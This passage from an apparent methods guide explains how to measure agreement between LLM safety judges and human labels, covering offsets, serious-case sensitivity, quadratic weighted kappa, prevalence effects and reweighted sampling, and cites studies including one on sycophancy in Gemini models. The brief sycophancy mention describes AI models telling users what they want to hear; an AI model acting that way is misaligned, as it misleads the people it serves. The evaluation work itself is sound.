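The judge rated the severe replies almost a full level too low, but its slight harshness on the many harmless replies cancelled most of that error in the overall average. Any imperfect judge will show some of this pattern, because it can only err upwards at level 0 and downwards at level 3. A safety team should still check the average error at the top levels separately, because those are the replies it is most important not to underrate.

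The largest offsets in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch came from a set of 258 essays by English learners, rated from 1 to 5 on six traits. Gemini was within one level of the label on 90.5% of ratings, compared with 98.2% between human raters. But it matched the label exactly on only 29.8%, compared with 51.4% for the human raters. Its offset was −0.77, and nearly all its errors were below the label. Raising every Gemini rating by one level doubled its exact accuracy to 59.6%, but the researchers chose that shift using the same essays, so the improvement is somewhat optimistic.

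The gold labels were part of the problem. Each essay had two human raters, and 46.8% of the labels were averages halfway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. Rounding down would have made Gemini's exact accuracy 57.6% and shrunk its offset to about −0.30, without changing any of its ratings. The Decider's offset would have gone from −0.46 to almost zero. A study with an even number of raters should therefore report its rounding rule and also calculate its results with the opposite rule.

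A judge's offset can differ between datasets, so subtracting the offset measured on one may not correct its ratings on another. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same wording of one criterion, how engaging a reply is, on two sets of chatbot dialogues. The offsets of Jev and the three language models were between −0.73 and −1.03 on the first set and between −0.01 and −0.31 on the second. Raising the ratings by one level increased exact accuracy from at most 26.7% to at least 69.5% on the first set but lowered it on the second. They suspect that the human raters judged each reply against the others in its set, a convention that isn't in the written criterion, but they inferred this after seeing the errors and haven't tested it.

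Judges often share the same errors, so asking a second judge doesn't solve the problem. On all seven ordinal panels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On the HelpSteer2 panel, for example, Jev and the three language models had an average QWK of 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. A shared offset or noise in the labels could explain some of this. On four of the six panels where the researchers could check, the human raters agreed with one another no better than the judges agreed with the labels.

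The judges also tended to give the same wrong answers. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language models' answers with Jev's on the 84 ordinal ratings where Jev was wrong but most confident. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, about twice the rate the researchers would expect if the errors were independent. A developer who treats agreement between two judges as confirmation would have accepted almost all of these wrong ratings.

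### Counting missed serious cases

Both accuracy figures count errors of the same size equally, wherever they fall on the scale. For safety, the most important errors are those that lead a team to overlook a harmful reply. Serious-case sensitivity measures these errors as the share of items placed at or above a chosen severity level by human raters that the judge also places there.

With the threshold at level 2, the invented table has 25 + 15 = 40 serious replies. The judge rated 13 + 2 + 5 + 7 = 27 of them 2 or higher and missed 13, so its sensitivity is 67.5%. It also raised eight false alarms among the 160 replies that people rated 0 or 1, a rate of 5%. These two figures should be reported together, because a judge that rated everything 3 would have a sensitivity of 100% and 160 false alarms. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold. With the threshold at level 3, the judge found only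 7 of the 15 serious replies, or 46.7%.

Within-one accuracy counts seven of the 13 missed replies as successes, because people rated them 2 and the judge rated them 1. If the judge had rated those seven replies 3 instead, it would still be one level off on each, so exact accuracy would stay at 73.0% and within-one accuracy at 96.0%. But sensitivity would rise from 67.5% to 85%.

A critical miss is a reply with a gold label of 2 or 3 that the judge rates 0. A team that reads only the replies rated above 0 won't see it, though it will see the nine serious replies that the judge rated 1. The table contains four critical misses, three serious and one severe. Correcting those four ratings would raise exact accuracy only from 73.0% to 75.0%. Correcting the ratings of four harmless replies that the judge rated minor would raise it by the same amount but benefit users far less.

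The team should define a critical miss before it sees the results, and base the definition on what will happen to replies at each level. If people review only replies rated 2 or higher, for example, a severe reply rated 1 will go unread, so it should also count as a critical miss.

### What to print beside the two percentages

The most useful addition is the full cross-table, with counts instead of percentages. Readers can calculate every figure in this section from it, and they can move the severity threshold if their own use of the judge calls for a different one. The text should also give the best constant answer for each measure, the offset and the number of critical misses. For the invented table, that takes only a few lines:

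> Exact accuracy was 73.0% (always answering 0 would give 60.0%). Within-one accuracy was 96.0% (always answering 1 would give 92.5%). The offset was −0.055 overall and −0.80 on severe replies. The judge rated 4 of 40 serious or severe replies as harmless.

The cross-table also needs a column for items that the judge didn't rate, because leaving them out can make its accuracy look better. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, one criterion asked whether a chatbot recovered from its own errors. Jev chose "Cannot assess / not applicable" for 17 of the 25 dialogues, often where human raters had also said that the question didn't apply. The researchers calculated exact accuracy only from the eight dialogues that Jev did rate, and it got all eight wrong.

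## Computing quadratic weighted kappa

Exact and within-one accuracy only partly reflect how far off a wrong rating is. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) accounts for the size of each error. It averages the squared distances between the judge's ratings and the gold labels, then compares that average with the one expected by chance. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, list three Kaggle machine-learning contests that used QWK, two on scoring students' writing and one on detecting diabetic eye disease. They add that the measure's behavior was poorly understood.

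### From Cohen's kappa to weighted kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the original, unweighted kappa in 1960 for categories with no order. Researchers can calculate it from disagreements as well as from matches:

- kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the invented table of 200 replies, the judge and the gold label differ on 27.0% of replies and would differ on 57.54% by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.270 / 0.5754 = 0.531.

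In 1968 Cohen added weights, so that some disagreements could count for more than others. Let *O*(*i*, *j*) be the share of items with gold level *i* and judge level *j*. Let *E*(*i*, *j*) be the share expected by chance, which is the share of gold labels at *i* times the share of judge ratings at *j*. Then:

- weighted kappa = 1 − Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) *O*(*i*, *j*) / Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) *E*(*i*, *j*)

For a scale with *k* levels, the usual weights are:

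- unweighted: 0 if *i* = *j*, otherwise 1
- linear: |*i* − *j*| / (*k* − 1)
- quadratic: (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²

The divisors keep the weights between 0 and 1, but they cancel because they appear in both sums. On a four-level scale, the quadratic weights can therefore be 0, 1, 4 and 9. QWK is then one minus the ratio of the observed mean squared disagreement to the mean squared disagreement expected by chance.

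The table shows the whole calculation for the 200 replies.

| Levels apart | Weight | Replies | Replies × weight | Replies expected by chance | Expected × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 146 | 0 | 84.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 46 | 46 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 35.8 | 143.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 14.4 | 129.6 |
| Total | | 200 | 83 | 200 | 337.6 |

The mean squared disagreement is 83 / 200 = 0.415, and chance would give 337.6 / 200 = 1.688. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.415 / 1.688 = 0.754. This means that the judge's mean squared disagreement is about a quarter of what chance would produce, not that the judge is right on 75% of replies.

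With linear weights, the observed mean is 63 / 200 = 0.315 and the expected mean is 0.898, which gives a kappa of 0.649. The same ratings give 0.531 without weights and 0.754 with quadratic weights. The weighted values are higher because the judge avoids large errors much better than small ones. By chance, about 50 replies would be two or more levels off, but the judge is that far off on only eight.

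### What raises and lowers the score

A little algebra shows what QWK depends on. For any two sets of ratings, the mean squared difference is

- variance of gold + variance of judge − 2 × covariance + offset²

where the variance measures how widely a set of ratings spreads around its own mean, and the covariance measures how far the two sets rise and fall together. (Both divide by the number of items, not by that number minus one.) If the judge's ratings had nothing to do with the gold labels, the covariance would be zero, so chance gives the same sum without that term. Putting the two into the formula for QWK leaves:

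- QWK = 2 × covariance / (variance of gold + variance of judge + offset²)

For the invented table, the covariance is 0.6365, the variances are 0.9194 and 0.7656, and the squared offset is 0.0030. QWK is therefore 2 × 0.6365 / (0.9194 + 0.7656 + 0.0030) = 0.754, as before. Vaughn and Justice derive an equivalent formula that uses the two lists of ratings without a cross-table.

QWK falls when the judge orders the items badly, when its ratings are more or less spread out than the gold labels, or when its ratings are higher or lower than the gold labels on average (an offset). Three hypothetical judges show these faults on the five replies used earlier, which have gold labels from 0 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

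| Judge | Ratings | Exact accuracy | Pearson's *r* | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one level too high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Avoids the extremes | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Swaps neighbouring replies | 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge that always rates one level too high has a QWK of 0.80, even though it never matches the gold label. The judge that swaps neighbouring levels has the same QWK. A developer could correct the first judge by subtracting one from every rating, but no constant shift would help the second, because its errors go in both directions.

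Pearson's *r*, the ordinary correlation coefficient, can tell these two judges apart. It is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, *s*(gold) and *s*(judge), so:

- QWK = *r* × 2 *s*(gold) *s*(judge) / (*s*(gold)² + *s*(judge)² + offset²)

The fraction after *r* is never more than 1, because *s*(gold)² + *s*(judge)² is at least 2 *s*(gold) *s*(judge). So when *r* is positive, QWK can't exceed *r*, and it equals *r* only if the spreads match and the offset is zero. In the invented table, *r* is 0.759 and the fraction is 0.994. Shifting or stretching all the judge's ratings could raise QWK by at most 0.005, so nearly all of the judge's shortfall from perfect agreement comes from how it orders the replies. A much larger gap between *r* and QWK would point to an offset or a difference in spread.

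Vaughn and Justice worked out that a linear model, a weighted sum of features, gets the highest QWK when the predictions that minimise squared error are stretched away from the mean by a factor of 1 / QWK. Predictions that minimise squared error bunch around the mean, and the stretch restores the spread of the gold labels. With a QWK of 0.75, predictions would sit a third further from the mean. A team that tunes a judge on QWK should therefore expect more extreme ratings than one that tunes it to minimise squared error.

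### The link to the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), an older family of statistics for numerical ratings, measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, credits Fleiss and Cohen (1973) with showing that QWK can be interpreted as an ICC. When the sample is large, QWK is close to the version of the ICC that counts an offset between raters as disagreement. On the 200 invented replies, that ICC is 0.755 and QWK is 0.754.

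Because of this link, findings about the ICC usually carry over to QWK, including its dependence on how varied the items are. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' average score differed from the students' average by about 10% of the scale on two of the benchmarks, one on sentence similarity and one on summaries. The ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for summaries. The errors were about the same size, but both the ICC and QWK measure errors relative to the differences between items. A judge that makes only small errors can therefore get a low QWK when the replies are very similar, which is a serious problem when nearly every reply is harmless.

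### Unequal steps and large errors

Squaring the distance treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. This is hard to defend on a severity scale, since the difference between no harm and minor harm is probably smaller than the difference between serious and severe harm. Vaughn and Justice mention the same objection for essay scores but do not resolve it.

A team can test how much the assumption matters by giving the levels other numbers and recalculating kappa. If the four levels in the invented table count as 0, 1, 3 and 6, so that each step is larger than the last, kappa is 0.740 instead of 0.754, so the spacing makes little difference to this judge's kappa. If the two values had been far apart, the team would need to justify its choice of numbers.

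If a scale's options have no order, no choice of spacing makes quadratic weights meaningful. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers in assessing the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. They coded the answers to individual questions from 5 for a clear "yes" down to 2 for a clear "no", with 1 for missing information and 0 for questions that didn't apply. Under quadratic weights, these codes give a disagreement between "yes" and "not applicable" a penalty of 25 and one between "no" and "not applicable" a penalty of 4, although "not applicable" has no position on a scale from "yes" to "no". Like the "Not Relevant" ratings in the VERA-MH study, such options should stay out of the weighted calculation.

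Squaring also gives rare, large errors a lot of influence. The single severe reply that the judge called harmless accounts for 9 of the 83 points of squared disagreement. Correcting that rating would raise QWK to 0.784, while correcting the rating of one minor reply that the judge called harmless would raise it only to 0.757.

Quadratic weights penalize large disagreements heavily. For safety ratings this is partly an advantage, because calling a severe reply harmless is the judge's worst possible error. The drawback is that a single data-entry mistake, or one gold label that a different panel would have set lower, could reduce kappa just as much. The team should read every reply on which the judge's rating differs from the gold label by two or more levels, and report how many there are.

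### Over-rating and under-rating

Swapping the rows and columns of a cross-table leaves QWK unchanged, since (*i* − *j*)² equals (*j* − *i*)². For safety, this is a more serious limitation than the spacing. If the columns of the invented table showed the gold labels and the rows showed a different judge's ratings, that judge would have the same QWK as the first, but its errors would run in the opposite direction.

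| | Original judge | Judge with the table reversed |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Offset | −0.055 | +0.055 |
| Serious or severe replies found | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) |
| Serious or severe replies rated harmless | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 of 160 (5.0%) | 13 of 165 (7.9%) |

Most safety teams would prefer the reversed judge because it misses fewer harmful replies, though it raises more false alarms. QWK doesn't reflect this preference, so reports have to include the offset and serious-case sensitivity alongside QWK.

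### The number of levels

QWK also depends on the number of levels in the scale. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that quadratic kappa tends to rise with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions, while linear kappa is less sensitive to it. Merging levels in the invented table shows the same pattern, even though the judgements stay the same.

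| Levels | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.531 | 0.649 | 0.754 |
| Three: 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0.580 | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Two: 0 or 1, 2 or 3 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

With two levels, all three versions of kappa give the same value. As the scale gets longer, unweighted kappa falls because there are more ways to miss by one level, and QWK rises because it penalizes those misses lightly compared with the largest possible errors. A QWK of 0.75 on a ten-level scale is therefore weaker evidence than a QWK of 0.75 on a three-level scale. Within one study, this problem does not arise if the human reference uses the same scale and weights as the judge.

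Changing the scale can also change how people and models rate, which makes the results harder to predict. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, each person and model scored the 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The best scale was 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers but 0–100 for sentence similarity, so the researchers recommend checking each task separately. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences may be due to chance.

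Their experiment shows that the numbers printed on a form can affect how people and models score, whatever statistic the researchers use afterwards. It doesn't test the effect that Brenner and Kliebsch describe, because raters could give fractions on all three scales and so were not limited to six levels on the 0–5 scale.

Warrens found that on scales with an odd number of levels, QWK sometimes does not depend on how often the raters agree on the middle level. This happens when one rater uses the highest level as often as the lowest, the second highest as often as the second lowest, and so on. He illustrates this with three tables that differ only in the number of items both raters place in the middle.

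| Items both raters place in the middle | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 68.0% | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 84.0% | 0.541 | 0.500 |

Adding 71 perfect matches at the middle level left QWK unchanged because one rater's mean in these tables lies exactly on that level. By the covariance formula, the extra matches then reduce the observed and expected squared disagreement in the same proportion.

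A four-level severity scale with mostly harmless replies can show a weaker form of the problem, even though it doesn't meet these conditions. The average rating in the invented table is between 0.6 and 0.7, so level 1 is close to the mean. Adding 100 replies with a judge rating and gold label of 1 would raise exact accuracy from 73.0% to 82.0% and linear kappa from 0.649 to 0.729. QWK would rise only from 0.754 to 0.766.

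Warrens concludes that researchers who report a single index for an ordinal scale should use linear weights. This argument is strong against a study that reports only QWK, but weaker against one that also reports exact accuracy and the full cross-table, because readers can then see how many ratings don't match exactly.

### Undefined values and miscoded levels

If the judge gives every reply the same level and the gold labels vary, the covariance is zero, so QWK is also zero. If all the judge's ratings and all the gold labels are the same level, the variances and the offset are zero as well, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. This can easily happen on a dimension such as harmful detail when none of the sampled replies contains any.

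In this case, the judge has matched every gold label, but the sample contained no harmful replies to detect. Reporting kappa as 1 would hide that limitation, and reporting it as 0 would suggest that the judge failed. The researchers should report exact accuracy, state that kappa is undefined, and look for more varied replies.

Another kind of error produces a believable number, which makes it harder to notice. Some software builds the list of levels from the ratings it receives and numbers them in order. If no rating on a scale of 0 to 3 happens to be 2, that software treats level 3 as the next step after level 1. For example, suppose ten replies have these ratings:

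- five rated 0 by both the judge and the gold label
- two rated 1 by both
- two rated 3 by both
- one with a gold label of 3 and a judge rating of 1

The correct QWK is 0.868. If level 2 is missing from the list, the judge's only error counts as one level instead of two, and QWK rises to 0.928. Omitting an unused level at either end of the scale does not change QWK, because the distances between the other levels stay the same.

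Storing ratings as words can cause a larger error. Software that sorts the four severity levels alphabetically would order them minor, none, serious, severe. It would then calculate a QWK of 0.518 for the invented table, because it would treat "none" as closer to "serious" than "minor" is.

The solution is to give the software the complete list of levels in the right order. *Agreement for Ordinal, Interval, & Ratio Ratings*, a textbook chapter on these statistics, assumes researchers know the possible ratings before the experiment. If they don't, it recommends an ICC. Running the invented table through the software first is a quick test of the set-up, since the result should be 0.754.

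### What the choice of weights does in practice

Quadratic weights usually give the highest kappa value. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison of 20 published tables, in 19 of which quadratic kappa was higher than linear kappa. Quadratic kappa is also higher in tables where the raters never differ by more than one level (Warrens, 2012, *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*).

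A small study from September 2026 shows how far apart the values can be. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated how ready 20 methods of governing AI systems in use were, on a scale from 1 (deployable now) to 4 (speculative). A second person independently rated seven of them. The two agreed on five methods and differed by one level on the other two, with these results:

- unweighted kappa: 0.53
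- linear weighted kappa: 0.63
- quadratic weighted kappa: 0.74

Ansari also reports that changing a single rating moves the QWK by about 0.13. If the raters had agreed on one more method, the QWK would have been 0.87. If the second rater had instead rated one level higher on a method that both had rated 1, it would have been 0.62. Seven items are too few for the choice of weights to matter much, and Ansari sensibly puts more trust in the raw counts. The study is still a good model for reporting because the instructions to the second rater named quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, and the paper reports all three kappas.

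Sometimes the order reverses, as it does in the risk-of-bias study. Liang and colleagues report both weighted kappas between each model and the human reviewers for five areas in which a trial can be biased, and for the overall conclusion. GPT-5's values were:

| Area | Linear kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.67 | 0.72 |
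| Measurement of the outcome | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Selective reporting | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Overall conclusion | 0.78 | 0.81 |

According to the study's text, the quadratic values "consistently exceeded" the linear ones, which implies that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. The table contradicts this for measurement of the outcome, and not only for GPT-5. The other two models had linear kappas of 0.28 and 0.27 but QWKs of 0.26 and 0.25. QWK falls below linear kappa only when the disagreements tend to be larger than those chance would produce. The models were often far from the reviewers in this area, so the cross-table would be most useful here.

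Reporting both values is therefore useful even for a team that prefers one of them. If QWK is clearly higher, the judge's errors are mostly small compared with those expected by chance. If the two values are close or QWK is lower, the team should check for groups of large errors before interpreting the score further.

### When to use linear or custom weights

Linear weights suit a study that treats a two-level error as about twice as bad as a one-level error, or that compares scales of different lengths. They are also simple to interpret. An ordinal scale can be split in two between any pair of adjacent levels, and each split has its own ordinary two-category kappa. Warrens explains that linear kappa is the average of these kappas, weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at each split.

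In the invented table, the three cuts give the following values.

| Cut | Kappa | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any harm | 0.667 | 53% |
| At most minor, or at least serious | 0.656 | 34% |
| Below severe, or severe | 0.558 | 13% |

The judge does worst at the cut that separates severe replies from the rest, and that cut has the least influence on the average of 0.649. A team that cares most about severe harm should report the kappa for that cut separately, whichever weights it uses for the whole scale.

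Custom weights can better reflect how serious each error is. The only requirements are that exact matches carry no penalty and that no weight is negative. A team could, for example, double the quadratic penalty whenever the judge's rating is below the gold label. The original judge would then score 0.740 and the reversed judge 0.769, so the judge that misses fewer harmful replies would now score higher. The difference is small, though, and much harder to explain than the difference between finding 67.5% and 77.1% of the harmful replies.

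Unequal penalties also complicate the human reference. Two human raters have equal standing, so the team has to calculate their kappa twice, treating each rater's scores as the gold label in turn, and average the results. Kappas calculated this way can't be compared directly with those from other studies, which won't have used the same penalties. Custom weights therefore work best as an addition to QWK, in a study where the team can describe the consequences of each kind of error. One example is a study of a judge that decides which replies a person reviews, where the errors are missed replies and false alarms.

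The team should choose the weights before it sees how the judge's ratings compare with the gold labels. The invented table gives a kappa of 0.531, 0.649 or 0.754 depending on the weights, and someone who had seen all three could find a reasonable argument for reporting the highest. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* warns that researchers may abuse lenient weights to make agreement look better than it is. Merging levels after seeing the results creates the same temptation, since in this table it would raise unweighted kappa from 0.531 to 0.656.

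A short note written before the comparison is enough to prevent this. For the invented study it could read:

> We will use the ordered levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 without merging any. Our main statistic will be quadratic weighted kappa, and we will also report linear weighted kappa, exact accuracy and the full cross-table. If kappa is undefined, we will say so and give no substitute value.

If the team can't decide on the weights in advance, it can try out different weights on a separate pilot set and leave the main set untouched. It can still change the weights later if it also reports the original choice.

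## Sampling items when severe ratings are rare

A judge's test results depend on which replies the team uses. In the invented table of 200 replies, people found some harm in 40% and severe harm in 7.5%. Everyday traffic usually contains far less harm. If the team had sampled its 200 replies from that traffic, nearly every figure would have differed, even with the same judge.

### The same judge on three samples

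Each row of the invented table shows how the judge rates replies at one gold level. For example, it rates 46.7% of the gold-severe replies as severe, 33.3% as serious, 13.3% as minor and 6.7% as harmless. The table below keeps those row percentages fixed and changes only the share of replies at each gold level (the prevalence).

| Share at levels 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Exact | Within-one | Mean squared disagreement | Same, by chance | QWK |
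|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 12.5 / 7.5% (invented table) | 73.0% | 96.0% | 0.415 | 1.688 | 0.754 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 60.1% | 91.6% | 0.735 | 2.450 | 0.700 |
| 90 / 6 / 3 / 1% | 83.3% | 97.9% | 0.232 | 0.577 | 0.598 |

Exact accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy at the four levels, weighted by each level's share of the sample. From harmless to severe, those accuracies are 86.7%, 55.0%, 52.0% and 46.7%, so a larger share of harmless replies brings the average closer to 86.7%. Within-one accuracy also depends on the mix of levels, since the judge is within one level on 98.3% of harmless replies but only 80% of severe ones.

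Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the judge's squared disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and the mix of severities in the sample affects both. In the mostly harmless sample, the judge's disagreement falls by 44%, but chance disagreement falls by 66% because nearly all the ratings are close together. QWK therefore drops even though exact accuracy rises. QWK also drops in the evenly spread sample, where chance disagreement rises by 45% but the judge's disagreement rises by 77%, because the sample has many more of the severe replies, which the judge rates least accurately.

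A sample can also inflate the judge's QWK. If half the replies were harmless, half were severe and none were in between, QWK would be 0.788, the highest value so far. A team that leaves out borderline replies because they are hard to label will raise QWK in the same way.

The judge's exact accuracy is highest on the mostly harmless sample, at 83.3%, but this is its least impressive result because always answering 0 would score 90.0% there. Always answering 1 would be within one level of the human rating on 99.0% of the items.

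Even the offset changes sign, from −0.055 in the invented table and −0.31 in the even sample to +0.10 in the mostly harmless one, so the same judge looks too lenient in one study and slightly too harsh in another. Serious-case sensitivity is much steadier (67.5%, 70% and 65%) because it depends only on replies that people rated 2 or 3. But the share of the judge's alarms that are correct falls from 77% in the invented table to 52% in the mostly harmless sample.

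A QWK of 0.75 in one study and 0.60 in another could therefore come from the same judge, so ranking judges tested on different samples is unreliable. The calculation also assumes that the judge treats all replies at the same severity level alike. But severe replies that testers provoke may be more blatant than those in everyday use, which would change the row percentages too.

### High agreement with a low kappa

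In extreme cases, two raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa below zero. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments. Two tax-law experts then rated the results from 1 to 5, mostly giving 4s and 5s. On the form of the summaries, the experts agreed exactly on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than one level, but their kappa was −0.11. These figures compare the experts with each other, but the same thing happens when a language-model judge is compared with human raters.

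The experts' average ratings, 4.86 and 4.93, are enough to reconstruct the cross-table.

| | Second expert: 4 | Second expert: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First expert: 4** | 0 | 4 |
| **First expert: 5** | 2 | 22 |

The first expert gave 24 fives and the second gave 26. If they had assigned those fives at random, they would have agreed on 80.6% of summaries on average, slightly more than they actually did.

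Piccioli and colleagues call this a textbook case of the "kappa paradox", citing Feinstein and Cicchetti's 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa*, and treat it as a fault in kappa. When one level dominates, chance agreement is almost as high as observed agreement, so small changes in either can change kappa a lot. In the table, kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11 if one of the experts' fours had fallen on the same summary. They rely instead on Gwet's AC2, which is designed to stay stable when ratings are this lopsided, and which came to 0.98.

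The other interpretation is that kappa is accurate and the problem is the sample. No summary received a 4 from both experts, so these data provide no evidence that they can recognise a weaker summary. Someone who gave every summary a 5 without reading it would have matched the first expert on 24 summaries and the second on 26, while the experts matched each other on only 22. When the experts rated how general the wording of each issue was, they agreed exactly on only 64.3% of items, but their QWK was 0.48 because their ratings varied more.

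For a safety judge, the second reading matters more, since the judge's job is to find the rare bad reply. But a low kappa on a sample like this doesn't prove that the judge is bad at that job, because the sample has too few bad replies to tell. Switching to another coefficient will produce a higher number without adding any information. Adding some flawed items, perhaps written by a weaker model, would test whether the raters notice the flaws.

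In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) reported percentage agreement instead of kappa because one of their two classes was so common that it could inflate chance agreement. They used GPT-5.1 to rate the safety of chatbot responses on five levels, then merged the levels into "safe" and "unsafe". On 100 randomly chosen responses, the judge matched the majority of three experts 90% of the time, with a 95% interval of 83% to 95%.

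That explains why kappa might be low, but makes the 90% agreement harder to interpret. Golchin and Wetter don't give the share of responses the experts called unsafe. The table shows what it would mean for several possible shares, assuming the judge calls as many responses unsafe as the experts do.

| Share unsafe | Agreement if the judge always answered "unsafe" | Kappa at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
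| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 95% | −0.05 |

The result could be strong, or it could be no better than giving every item the same rating. A two-by-two table of counts would show which, and it would be shorter than the argument against kappa.

Golchin and Wetter also point out that the judge's 90% is higher than the 82% average agreement between pairs of experts, which is the unequal comparison described earlier. If the experts' errors were independent and equally common in both classes, another expert of the same quality would match the majority on about 88% of responses. The judge's result is therefore good, but it isn't evidence that the judge beats the experts.

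Even a respectable kappa can depend on very few items. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was the judge, and five people rated 73 of the responses. The judge's yes-or-no verdict matched the human consensus on 95.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.78. But labeling every response as not sycophantic would have matched on 87.7%, because people had called only nine responses sycophantic. The judge missed three of those nine.

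The 95% interval for that kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Kappa would have been 0.86 if the judge had detected one more of the nine, and 0.69 if it had missed one more. Keough therefore describes 0.78 as consistent with substantial agreement, not as a precise estimate.

The paper also corrects the human reference. An earlier version gave the raters' agreement with one another as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which Keough withdrew because the released data did not reproduce it. The replacement is an average kappa of 0.58 between pairs of raters on the yes-or-no verdict, and only 0.21 on the full scale of 1 to 5. The 0.58 leaves out one of the ten pairs, in which one rater gave the same label to all 18 shared responses. Keough calls kappa undefined for that pair, but it is zero unless the other rater also used a single label, and including it lowers the average to 0.52. (The raters were hardly independent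 in any case, since Keough was one of them and three were family members.)

### Choosing which replies people rate

A random sample of everyday traffic is the simplest choice, and its agreement figures apply to the judge in use without adjustment. But it contains few severe replies. If 1% of replies are severe, a random sample of 200 will include two on average, and about one such sample in eight will include none. To expect 15 severe replies, the team would need people to read about 1,500.

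A stratified sample solves this by dividing the replies into groups, called strata, and taking a chosen number from each. Ideally the strata would be the gold levels, but this requires a larger pool that people have already rated, for instance when a team tests a new judge on replies from an earlier study. Otherwise the team has to group the replies by expected severity, based on something it knows before anyone rates them, such as the topic of the prompt, a user complaint, or the level of risk written into a simulated user's profile. This works well as long as the choice doesn't depend on the judge, because replies the judge gets wrong then have the same chance of selection as similar replies it gets right.

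When a team samples by expected severity, the replies that are easiest to identify in advance as harmful are often also the easiest for the judge to rate. A sample full of explicit requests for dangerous instructions provides little evidence of how well the judge would rate a reply that calmly explains away the symptoms of a heart attack. The team should therefore also sample some replies from the groups it expects to be harmless.

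The judge's score is the most convenient basis for strata, since the judge has usually rated every reply already. The team might pick 100 replies that the judge rated 2 or 3 and 100 that it rated 0 or 1. This is an efficient way to estimate how many of the judge's high ratings are correct, but a poor way to find severe replies the judge missed, because they are scattered thinly among thousands of low-rated ones. Leaving out the low-rated replies would be worse, because the team could not find any misses.

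The method of selection determines which figures the team can use as they stand:

| Replies chosen by | Can be used without adjustment | Needs adjustment before it describes everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Everything | Nothing |
| Gold level | The judge's accuracy at each gold level | Overall accuracy, QWK, offset, share of alarms that are correct |
| Judge's rating | The share of each judge rating that people confirm | Overall accuracy, QWK, offset, serious-case sensitivity |

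When items are sampled from strata based on expected severity, every figure needs adjusting. The adjustment will make little difference to accuracy at each gold level if the judge treats equally severe replies alike.

Keough used another selection rule, choosing the 73 responses because the judge's three votes on them had differed widely. The judge's verdicts were unanimous on about 98% of the full set. Testing uncertain cases is a good way to find a judge's weaknesses, but the resulting 95.9% and the kappa of 0.78 describe the judge only on a small, unusual group of responses, not on the full set.

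### Reweighting the sample to match everyday use

To estimate how the judge performs in use, the team can weight each rated reply by the number of replies it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. This is called inverse-probability weighting.

In this invented example, a judge has rated 10,000 replies, and people then check 100 replies that it flagged and 100 that it did not.

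| Judge's rating | Replies in use | Checked by people | Weight | Found serious or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| 0 or 1 | 9,500 | 100 | 95 | 2 |

In the sample, the judge caught 80 of 82 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 97.6%. After weighting, the 80 catches represent 400 replies and the two misses represent 190, so the judge's estimated sensitivity in use is 400 / 590, or 67.8%.

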